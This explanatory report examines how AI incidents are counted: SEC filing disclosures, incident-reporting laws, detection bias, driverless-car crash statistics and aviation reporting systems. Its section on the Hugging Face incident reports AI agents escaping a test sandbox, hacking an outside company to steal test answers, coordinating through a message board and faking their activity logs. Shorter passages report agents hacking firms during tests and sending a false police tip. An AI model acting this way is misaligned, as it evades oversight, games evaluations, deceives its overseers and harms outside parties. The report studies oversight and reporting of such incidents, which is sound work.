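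The researchers compared incidents with filings by risk type. Language models sorted each incident, and each AI warning in the filings, into one of 24 types from the MIT AI Risk Repository, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. An incident counted as disclosed if the company's next regular filing warned of the same type of risk, or if the company reported the incident itself. For example, in November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings before and after warned of that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but neither filing warned of that type of risk.

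| | Warned before the incident | Did not warn before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Did not disclose afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents therefore belonged to a risk type that the company had not disclosed before or after the incident. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which a system malfunctions, makes errors or comes under attack, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. System failures outnumber social system harms by about 5 to 1 in the matched sample, but by about 130 to 1 among incidents with a disclosed risk type.

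Companies that list many risks will match some incidents by chance, so Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. Companies had warned in advance of 1% of social system harms, compared with 29% in the shuffled data. The researchers suggest that companies disclose a harm once somebody can make them pay for it. An injured driver can sue, but no individual has a claim when a harm falls on the general public. This explanation is plausible, though the study did not measure what the incidents cost the companies.

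A match by risk type shows only that a company warned of something similar. Two language models independently checked 94 matched incidents, and each judged that in 89 of them the warning described the kind of harm that occurred. But almost half of the matches relied on a general sentence, so a stricter test would find less disclosure. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about false answers from its Bing chatbot.

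Looser definitions of disclosure lower the share of incidents with no disclosure from 50% to 42% if risks are sorted into seven broad domains, and to 26% if any AI warning counts. The definition matters most for social system harms, where the undisclosed share falls from 98% to 58% with the seven domains. A warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would then also count as disclosing damage to the news media. Companies disclose system failures more often than social system harms under all three definitions, but the 2% disclosure rate for social system harms depends on the narrowest one.

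The undisclosed share also fell, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This mostly reflects a change in what companies warn about. The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a risk type, 94% of them in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% of the 972 came within a year after an incident of the same type at that company.

### Incidents that companies name

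A company can warn that its chatbot might produce harmful content without disclosing cases where it did. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) had already measured this more directly in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. From 1,389 AIID incidents between 2019 and 2026, they linked 307 to 21 companies listed in the US, then searched each company's filings over the 12 months after the incident. Companies identified the incident in four cases (1.3%) and mentioned only a related lawsuit or investigation in three more. In 278 cases, companies discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms, but only 84 of those passages matched both the technology and the harm. To check the search, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the remaining incidents and found nothing they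 had missed. That result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%.

The named incidents were mostly expensive or already in legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car company. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors appeared in a filing, nor did any of the 70 involving misinformation or other harmful content. The seven disclosed cases were too few to show whether companies disclose severe harms more often than mild ones.

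The two studies largely agree, but both draw on the AIID, so they do not independently confirm each other. Both also started with incidents that were already public and then looked for them in filings, so they can estimate how often companies report incidents that outsiders know about, but not how many incidents only the companies know about.

Filings are a poor second list for capture–recapture, which needs one that is not skewed toward incidents already in the news. Companies name too few incidents in their filings, and those they name tend to be costly enough to attract reporters. The filings also exclude private companies. In Allmendinger and colleagues' databases, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, but it does not appear in the matched sample. Matching also changes the mix of harms. Malicious use makes up 43% of all the incidents but only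 8% of the matched ones, mainly because the records often don't name a company.

### What companies must report

Several governments now require developers to report some incidents directly to officials. The rules cover only a narrow range of events.

| | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force |
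| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| White House process | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents | "Immediately" | No binding rule |

California's definition covers four kinds of event. Three require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A California Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic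 risk. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law with the same 72-hour deadline and starting date as New York's. It also says the European definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission's non-binding guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches. Under the AI Act's separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, companies notify national authorities rather than the public.

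The federal process in the US began after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how the White House's Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's term for AI, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and gave Emil Michael, a senior defense official, the job of building a reporting system. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies still face pressure, because Michael has threatened to use export controls against those that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export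 Controls*.

The day after the meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company.

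### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran AI agents through an internal cybersecurity test. According to the news site Mission Local, the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other notes, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

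At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured. The faked logs resemble the deception that the law covers, but deception counts only when it materially increases catastrophic risk. Later that month OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

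It is unclear whether the company had to report the attack in Europe. According to Fischer and Presta, it notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Under the later US guidance, the attack would almost certainly count as a control incident, because the agents had instructions to hack within the test but not to leave it. The same event could therefore appear in one official count but not another.

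The public knows about this attack partly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Several other known cases also involved outsiders. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google disclosed the hacks nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If an agent breaks its restrictions without leaving the company's own network, there is no outside victim to report it. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent breakouts that reached other organizations.

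Disclosure can also be incomplete when an incident is widely known. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular behavior in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

### Published thresholds and discretionary silence

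If a law requires companies to report only incidents above a severity threshold, the reports form a truncated dataset, which is one that leaves out every unit on one side of a cutoff. The unreported incidents are missing not at random, because they are left out for their low severity. But if the threshold is clear and companies obey it, the analyst knows that the probability of an incident being recorded is one above the threshold and zero below it. The analyst can then use the pattern above the threshold to estimate what lies below.

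Suppose companies must report every AI incident that causes more than $1 million in damage. In one year they report 20, and two of those caused more than $10 million. Damage from accidents often follows a power law, in which the number of incidents above a given size shrinks by a constant factor whenever the size is multiplied by ten:

number above x = number above c × (c ÷ x)^α

Here c is the threshold and α describes how quickly large incidents become rare. Raising the threshold from $1 million to $10 million reduces the count from 20 to 2. Both change by a factor of ten, so α is 1. Lowering the threshold from $1 million to $100,000 should then increase the count tenfold, to 200 incidents, 180 of which would have fallen below the law's threshold.

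This estimate is sensitive to the number of reports above $10 million. With four such reports instead of two, the factor would be five and the estimate 100 incidents. With only one, the estimate would be 400. The analyst also has to assume that the same pattern continues below the threshold, and cannot confirm this from the reports. But every assumption is explicit, and the analyst can repeat the calculation with other values of α.

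When companies may choose which incidents to publish, 20 reports might cover every incident that occurred or only a tenth of them. A company might publish minor incidents to appear candid while concealing serious ones, which would make incidents look less severe than they are. Another might disclose only serious incidents because a newspaper is about to reveal them, which would make incidents look more severe. An outsider cannot tell from the reports which motive was at work. An analyst can still compute bounds, but they will be very wide.

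Actual reporting rules fall between these two cases. The SEC's materiality standard is a threshold, but each company applies it to its own circumstances, and an incident that would alarm a small firm's investors may be trivial for Amazon. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents. California's SB 53 sets a public threshold, but the chair of the State Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The threshold is also very high. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it or its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Even if every company complied, the reports might include no breakouts, leaving analysts nothing to extrapolate from.

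The White House process puts strong pressure on companies to disclose incidents but has no published cutoff for which incidents to report, so its reports will be hard to interpret. If companies disclose more incidents in 2027 than in 2026, the cause could be more failures or greater fear of the federal government.

### Why careful companies can look dangerous

A company can report only the failures it notices. Suppose two companies each have agents that complete a million tasks a year, and both publish every failure they find.

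| | Company that monitors closely | Company that barely monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share detected | 80% | 10% |
| Failures published | 800 | 400 |
| Published failure rate | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| True failure rate | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The company with better monitoring is four times as safe as its competitor but appears half as safe. If the competitor monitored as well, its published count would rise from 400 to 3,200 with no increase in failures. Executives who expect customers and regulators to compare these counts have a reason not to monitor too closely.

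Anthropic has searched stored transcripts for incidents nobody had noticed. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, and it became the task force's first case. It also disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which it detected only in late September. Hoefer describes how the police criticized the delay. That criticism was reasonable, but a company that never looked for such incidents might have avoided it.

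An outside auditor could correct a comparison of two companies' published failure counts by estimating each company's detection rate. The auditor would plant 100 known failures in each company's logs and count how many the company found. Suppose the companies published counts of 800 and 400, and found 80 and 10 of the planted failures. Dividing the published counts by 0.8 and 0.1 would give estimated totals of 1,000 and 4,000. This works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the auditor will overestimate the detection rate and underestimate the number of failures.

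### Proposals for better reporting

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face attack would then have been reportable in California. Lower thresholds would also improve the statistics. In the damage example, a $100,000 threshold would produce about 200 reports, so the analyst would no longer have to guess at that range.

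Reporting near misses means more reports, many of them about events with no consequences. California's Office of Emergency Services has said that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Near misses are also harder to define than injuries. According to Hoefer, the federal guidance describes them as events that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of a control incident, and two honest companies could apply that phrase very differently. Near-miss reports would be useful for learning how controls fail, but counts of them would be a poor basis for ranking companies.

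*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC clarify the existing threshold for disclosure to investors by specifying which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures and major outages. Companies would have less discretion over what to report, and analysts would have a clearer cutoff to use when modeling the missing data. But the rule would still omit most harms that cost the company nothing.

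GovAI also wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve. This may be its most valuable proposal for estimating failure rates, because an auditor could later draw a random sample of the preserved runs and count the failures, including those the company never noticed. The logs have to be trustworthy, and the Hugging Face agents showed that they may not be. The federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs. Developers would have to pay for storage and protect any personal information in the records.

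They would also preserve the kind of written record that plaintiffs' lawyers look for, and Hoefer points out that regulators and prosecutors could use it too. The legal risk varies by type of incident. Fischer and Presta note that the main US anti-hacking law requires proof of intentional access, so companies are mostly not responsible when their agents break into other systems on their own. Lawsuits over injuries or financial losses are a more serious concern and could easily cost more than California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation.

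GovAI therefore suggests piloting safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting incidents early and candidly. If the protection were too broad, a negligent company could escape liability by reporting promptly. A narrower version could prevent courts from using the report itself as evidence but still let victims sue over the underlying facts. Either version would encourage companies to disclose incidents they already know about, but not to look for others unless the protection also required adequate monitoring. A pilot would probably increase the number of reported incidents, but that could be because companies had become more open, not because more incidents had occurred. To check, a regulator could have auditors examine random samples of logs from before and during the pilot and calculate what share of the failures in them the companies had reported.

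## Driverless-car crashes and the human comparison

US companies that run driverless cars must report their crashes to a federal regulator, and one of them, Waymo, also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Analysts can calculate a crash rate for Waymo and compare it with the rate for human drivers, whose crashes appear in police records. But companies report far more of their minor crashes than human drivers do, so a direct comparison makes driverless cars look more dangerous than they are.

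### Two unequal records

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order in 2021 to find safety defects. Unlike the AI incident laws in California and the EU, the order covers minor events. Until June 16, 2025, companies had to report any contact on a public road that caused or allegedly caused any injury or property damage, if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. In one case that counted as a crash, a car scraped its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its own study.

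Companies can detect such contacts because their cars carry many sensors. They also have a strong reason to report them, since penalties under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than a set amount of damage, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even these crashes, some because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, cite a federal estimate that 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. The chance that a damage-only crash is recorded is therefore close to 100% for a driverless car and about 40% for a human driver.

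Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, criticize a 2024 paper by Cummings that compared all of Waymo's reported crashes with only the human crashes in police records and concluded that Waymo crashed four times as often as human drivers. Their own figures give the same ratio when compared this way, with 16.5 crashes per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco and 4.1 for human drivers in police records nationally.

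The order also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under a human's supervision. Crashes involving these systems can easily go missing from the data because most of the cars belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one whose cars do not, simply because it learns of more.

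### How the 2025 change broke the time series

Since June 16, 2025, companies have had to report a damage-only crash if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they generally have to report it only if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. If a human driver bumps a waiting Waymo and causes $500 of damage, the crash no longer has to appear in the data, though it would have to if the Waymo had bumped the other car.

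The number of reports per mile should therefore fall without any improvement in safety, and driverless cars should appear to cause a larger share of their crashes. In the insurance institute's sample of 736 crashes from before the change, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 68, or 9%. In another 528, it was not the striking vehicle and the crash was too minor for a typical driver to report to the police. If the new rule had excluded all 528, the total would have fallen by 72%, to 208, and the automated car would have been the striking vehicle in 33% of the remaining crashes. The real effect is probably smaller, because a light bump can break an expensive sensor and because companies must still report any crash in which a vehicle strikes a pedestrian or cyclist.

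The same amendment removed most duplicate reporting. Previously, a manufacturer and an operator might each report the same crash and then send updates, so the institute's researchers had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 distinct incidents.

Growing fleets, by contrast, increase the count. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that companies will file about 5,425 reports of automated-driving crashes a year under the narrower rule, several times the number of incidents in the institute's three and a half years of data. A chart of raw counts would combine the effects of this growth and the rule change. NHTSA publishes the data from before and after the change in separate files, but analysts who join them have to correct for the change themselves.

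One solution is to track only crashes that companies had to report under both versions, such as those with an injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo (2025) took this approach in its release notes and stopped comparing its total for all property-damage crashes with a human benchmark, because no human data follow the same lopsided rule.

### Scaling up the human count

Researchers have tried three ways of making the human and driverless crash records comparable. They have estimated how many human crashes went unreported, discarded company reports of crashes that a human driver would not have reported, or looked only at crashes serious enough that both records should include them.

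To account for unreported crashes, an analyst divides the recorded count by the recording probability. If 60% of damage-only crashes go unreported, police records contain 40% of them, so the analyst divides by 0.4, or equivalently multiplies by 2.5.

Kusano and colleagues applied this method to Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, through October 2023. Waymo's cars had 63 relevant crashes, or 8.8 per million miles. For human drivers in the same cities, police recorded 4.68 per million miles, made up of 1.92 with injuries and 2.76 with damage only. The adjustment works as follows:

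injury crashes: 1.92 ÷ 0.68 = 2.8

damage-only crashes: 2.76 ÷ 0.40 = 6.9

The adjusted human rate is about 9.7, so Waymo's is 9% lower. But this difference depends heavily on the assumed share of damage-only crashes that go unreported. The injury adjustment is the same in every row of the table except the first.

| Damage-only human crashes assumed unreported | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate of 8.8 is |
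|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for either type | 4.7 | 88% higher |
| 50% | 8.3 | 6% higher |
| 60% | 9.7 | 9% lower |
| 77% | 14.8 | 41% lower |
| 84% | 20.1 | 56% lower |

Waymo's rate of property-damage crashes appears lower than the human rate only if more than about 54% of human drivers' crashes go unreported. The federal estimate is 60%, but it comes from police data, insurance claims and a telephone survey, and nobody knows the true figure to within six percentage points. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) puts the share at 77% for passenger vehicles in rear-end collisions, which often cause only slight damage. Kusano and colleagues cite an estimate of 84% from a study that installed cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. They rightly conclude that the comparison for all property-damage crashes is inconclusive. Even if 60% were exactly right, chance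 variation in Waymo's 63 crashes means its rate could be anywhere from 33% lower to 20% higher than the human rate.

A national adjustment factor can also be wrong for a particular city. In San Francisco, the adjusted human rate was 10.5 crashes per million miles, which made Waymo's rate 57% higher. But a study using recording equipment in ride-hailing cars there found 64.9 crashes per million miles, which made Waymo's rate 70% lower. The equipment probably picked up curb strikes that caused no damage, so 64.9 is too high for a fair comparison. The adjusted rate may be too low because California's records contain unusually few damage-only crashes relative to injury crashes.

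### Cutting down the company count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the insurance institute, took the opposite approach in *Rise of the machines*. They left the human police records as they were and removed minor crashes from the company reports. They began with the 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also excluded two with too little description to judge, which left 736.

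The researchers then read the company's account of each crash and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police if the car had been an ordinary one, without costly sensors or a company name on its doors. They counted every crash in which an airbag deployed as reportable. They usually counted a crash as not reportable if someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. They classed 80 crashes as reportable, 79 as possibly reportable and 577 as not reportable. To avoid favoring the driverless cars, they kept the first two groups, together 22% of the sample.

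The researchers also needed mileage to calculate rates. Waymo was the only company that published enough of it, so the comparison covers only Waymo's cars operating without a human driver. The human mileage came from the Federal Highway Administration. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in this period, so the researchers removed freeways from the human data.

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate is |
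|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result means little, since one crash fewer would have halved Waymo's rate there.

The overall result depends on the researchers' judgment, but it could hold even if they made many mistakes. They dismissed 308 of the sample's 372 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor. Waymo's rate would have been about 83% higher than the human rate if they had kept all 372, and 88% lower if they had kept only the 25 they were sure about. The two rates would have been equal with about 203 reportable Waymo crashes, which would mean the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308, or 45%. The company reports provide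 a rough check because they often include whether the police were involved. Across all companies, they included this for 16% of the crashes that the researchers dismissed, 42% of the possible ones and 68% of the reportable ones.

This method avoids the uncertain national factor, but it requires people to read every report. Teoh and colleagues call this approach unsustainable as fleets grow, and they are probably right, given the thousands of new reports each year. Language models could do some of the reading. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, discussed below, already uses one to sort crash descriptions by type.

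### Why San Francisco looks different

Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is about half as large as in Phoenix or Los Angeles, mainly because the recorded human crash rate there is so low. Police practice is one likely reason. The San Francisco Police Department's *DGO 9.02: Vehicle Crashes* does not require officers to report crashes without injuries, apart from listed exceptions such as those involving a school bus or a suspected drunk driver. But officers must document every crash involving an autonomous vehicle. A marked-up text by the San Francisco Police Department (2023) suggests that the general exemption is older than the study period. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, says that most non-injury collisions produce no official report because the police have limited resources.

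The institute's data fit this explanation. For every 100 human crash involvements with an injury or death, police records contain 87 with neither in the San Francisco area, compared with 129 in Los Angeles and 242 in Phoenix. If the San Francisco area had the same ratio as Los Angeles, its human rate would be 2.9 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 47% lower than that. With Phoenix's ratio, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than the human rate, though Arizona's lower damage threshold makes Phoenix a less suitable comparison.

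Geography probably matters at least as much. Teoh and colleagues calculated human rates for whole urban areas, and the San Francisco area includes Oakland and other places where the city's police rules do not apply. Waymo drove mostly within the city. For the city alone, Kusano and colleagues report a human rate of 5.86 police-recorded crashes per million miles in 2022, more than twice the institute's figure for the wider area. Waymo's rate of 1.56 would be 73% lower than that. This comparison is rough because the years and methods differ, but both explanations imply that 35% understates Waymo's advantage.

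The institute's researchers judged each crash from its description, so the rule that officers must document every autonomous-vehicle crash did not directly inflate Waymo's count in the study. The rule would distort a comparison of actual police reports, because officers would document a scratch on a Waymo but not the same scratch on a private car.

### Comparing crashes that are hard to miss

If an airbag deploys or someone is badly hurt, the crash is much more likely to enter both records. The drawback is that such crashes are rare. Kusano and colleagues did not compare airbag deployments or serious injuries in 2023 because 7 million miles contained too few of them. Waymo now reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, which is enough for both. Its latest comparison again excludes freeways:

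| Crash outcome | Waymo per million miles | Human per million miles | Waymo's rate is | Adjustment for unreported human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | None |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | None |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | Assumes 32% unreported |

The factor that decided the earlier comparison has little effect here. Without the 32% adjustment, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo also adjusts the human rates to reflect the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. In 2024, this raised the injury benchmark by 29%. If an adjustment of that size were also removed, Waymo's injury rate would still be roughly two thirds lower than the human rate.

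These figures also support the view that the institute's San Francisco result reflects how people record crashes. Waymo's injury rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, 71% lower in Phoenix and 65% lower in Los Angeles. Its rate of airbag deployments is 84% lower in San Francisco and 77% lower in each of the other two cities. Of the three cities, San Francisco is where Waymo compares best with human drivers on both measures, but it ranked last in the institute's study.

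Police reports can miss even severe injuries. *SF's Severe Traffic Injuries Have Been Heavily Underestimated* (2015), a Streetsblog SF article, described research by the city's health department on 515 patients admitted to San Francisco General Hospital with severe traffic injuries in a single year. Police reports accounted for only about 200 of them. Airbag deployments in San Francisco may also go unrecorded if nobody is hurt, since officers don't have to report such crashes. Both gaps lower the recorded human rate and so make Waymo look worse than it should.

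Missing information on Waymo's side has the opposite effect. The company confirms serious injuries from police reports, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the report in time. Its figures imply about three confirmed crashes with serious injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. If another ten crashes had caused serious injuries, the reduction would be 78%. That would still be large, but the 95% figure depends on very few crashes.

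Injury rates also favor driverless cars because some travel empty, leaving fewer people who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their comparison had no one inside. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it does not show that the software is better at avoiding crashes. Airbag deployments are a better test because Waymo says its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Deaths remain too rare to compare separately.

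With this much mileage, comparing severe outcomes is the most convincing of the three methods because it doesn't depend on an uncertain factor or hundreds of individual judgments. It cannot show whether driverless cars have more or fewer minor crashes, and it would show almost nothing about a new company with a few million miles.

### Missing mileage and redacted accounts

All these rates describe Waymo. Of the 159 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, 89 involved Waymo, 50 involved Cruise, which has since closed, and 20 involved Zoox and others. The 70 crashes that didn't involve Waymo have no usable mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for those companies. Mileage is probably not missing at random either, because a company with a poor crash rate has little reason to publish its mileage. Waymo's record is therefore weak evidence about its competitors.

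*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that counts from the Standing General Order are useful for monitoring incidents but cannot support claims about relative safety without exposure data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types among automated and human-driven cars, which requires no mileage data and can include every company. It uses two definitions of a police-reportable crash to see how much the choice affects the results. However, the mix doesn't show how often cars crash, because a company that halved every type of crash would still have the same mix.

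Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their written accounts of crashes confidential. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the accounts contained redactions and some companies had redacted theirs completely. The researchers want NHTSA to forbid complete redaction, standardize descriptions of damage, and require companies to report mileage by month and location. NHTSA invited comments on the order in 2026 and then kept it unchanged, so companies still do not have to report mileage.

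Companies may also fail to report everything they should. NHTSA settled with Cruise over its incomplete reporting of a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Outsiders have few ways to find such omissions. The local news site The Frisc looked for one injury case in San Francisco's collision database and found an entry with no information about the kind of car involved. Lawyers in that case are still negotiating which of Waymo's information a court may release.

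The institute's study is independent of Waymo, but it relies on the company's mileage and crash reports. The overall result would reverse only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it claimed. Unreported severe crashes are also unlikely to explain the result, because the other driver, the police or a hospital would often know about them.

Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* also argues that being safer than human drivers is better than nothing but still too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the human rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a driverless car "safe." Streetsblog SF also objects that the institute's study covers only collisions, so it leaves out driverless cars that park in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. If a stalled car delays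 an ambulance and a patient dies, the Standing General Order does not require a report, because no vehicle has hit anything.

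## Voluntary reports and active monitoring in medicine and aviation

Aviation and medicine have collected safety reports for decades, and researchers in both fields have compared them with records that don't depend on anyone choosing to report, such as flight recorder data. They found that people report anywhere from 4% to about 90% of events, depending on the type of event, so no single multiplier can turn a count of reports into a rate. The US database of problems with AI medical devices has the same weakness, and researchers have no comparable second record of those problems to check it against.

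### Pilots' reports and flight recorders

In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington because its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, but only that company's pilots heard about it. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how these events led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has taken voluntary, confidential reports since 1976. NASA runs the system and withholds the names of people who report from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which offers them limited immunity if they report within ten days. NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month.

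Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of 50 reports about drones, warns that the agency receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their altitude but does not know whether these are more than half of all such events or a small fraction. Near collisions may also seem to cluster in one area only because pilots there know the reporting program better. NASA treats the number of reports as a lower limit on the number of events, which is safe as long as nobody counts two pilots' reports of the same event as two events.

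The public database adds a second filter. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, it contains less than 20% of submitted reports, and NASA describes the ones it includes as "the most engaging, pertinent reports." They are useful for learning why things go wrong but are a poor basis for counting how often they do.

Flight recorders log every flight, so airlines can use them to check what pilots report. In *Analysis of event severity of Flight Data Monitoring versus pilots’ reporting rate*, Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite compared recorder data with pilots' reports for 123,140 flights by a major European airline between 2019 and 2021. The airline's software searched the data for events, such as excessive speed or a ground-proximity warning, that are precursors of four kinds of accident. The researchers checked which of these events the pilots had reported.

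| Precursor of | Events in the recorder data | Events per 1,000 flights | Reported by pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the runway | 2,327 | 18.9 | 101 (4%) |
| Loss of control | 895 | 7.3 | 149 (17%) |
| Flying into terrain | 307 | 2.5 | 55 (18%) |
| Mid-air collision | 173 | 1.4 | 93 (54%) |
| All four | 3,702 | 30.1 | 398 (11%) |

Runway events outnumber mid-air events by 13 to 1 in the recorder data, but the two are almost equally common in the pilots' reports. This is partly because pilots must report some collision alerts. Nichanian and colleagues also suggest that pilots recognize outside threats, such as another aircraft, more readily than problems with their own flying.

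Runway events had the highest average severity but the lowest reporting rate, so severity doesn't explain the pattern. Pilots reported 14% of all events in the mildest severity band, 6% in the second, 11% in the third and 20% in the most severe. An analyst who assumed that reporting rises steadily with severity would therefore have modeled the missing reports incorrectly.

Recorder data also have gaps. Software finds only the events it is programmed to look for, and the data rarely show what the crew was thinking. Rates can shift as more operators join a program. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that unstable approaches by corporate aircraft in its monitoring program fell from 12.8% in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009. Those are true rates for the monitored flights, but operators were joining throughout that period, and the change in membership may explain some of the drop.

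A survey can supply a denominator without recorders, but it relies on memory. For its National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, NASA asked pilots how many hours and flights they had flown and how many safety events they had experienced. A National Academies committee reviewed the answers and found that 11 pilots had reported 338 of the 350 events of one type. Many pilots also seemed to have rounded their numbers. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports the committee's conclusion that the survey should not be used to measure rates or trends.

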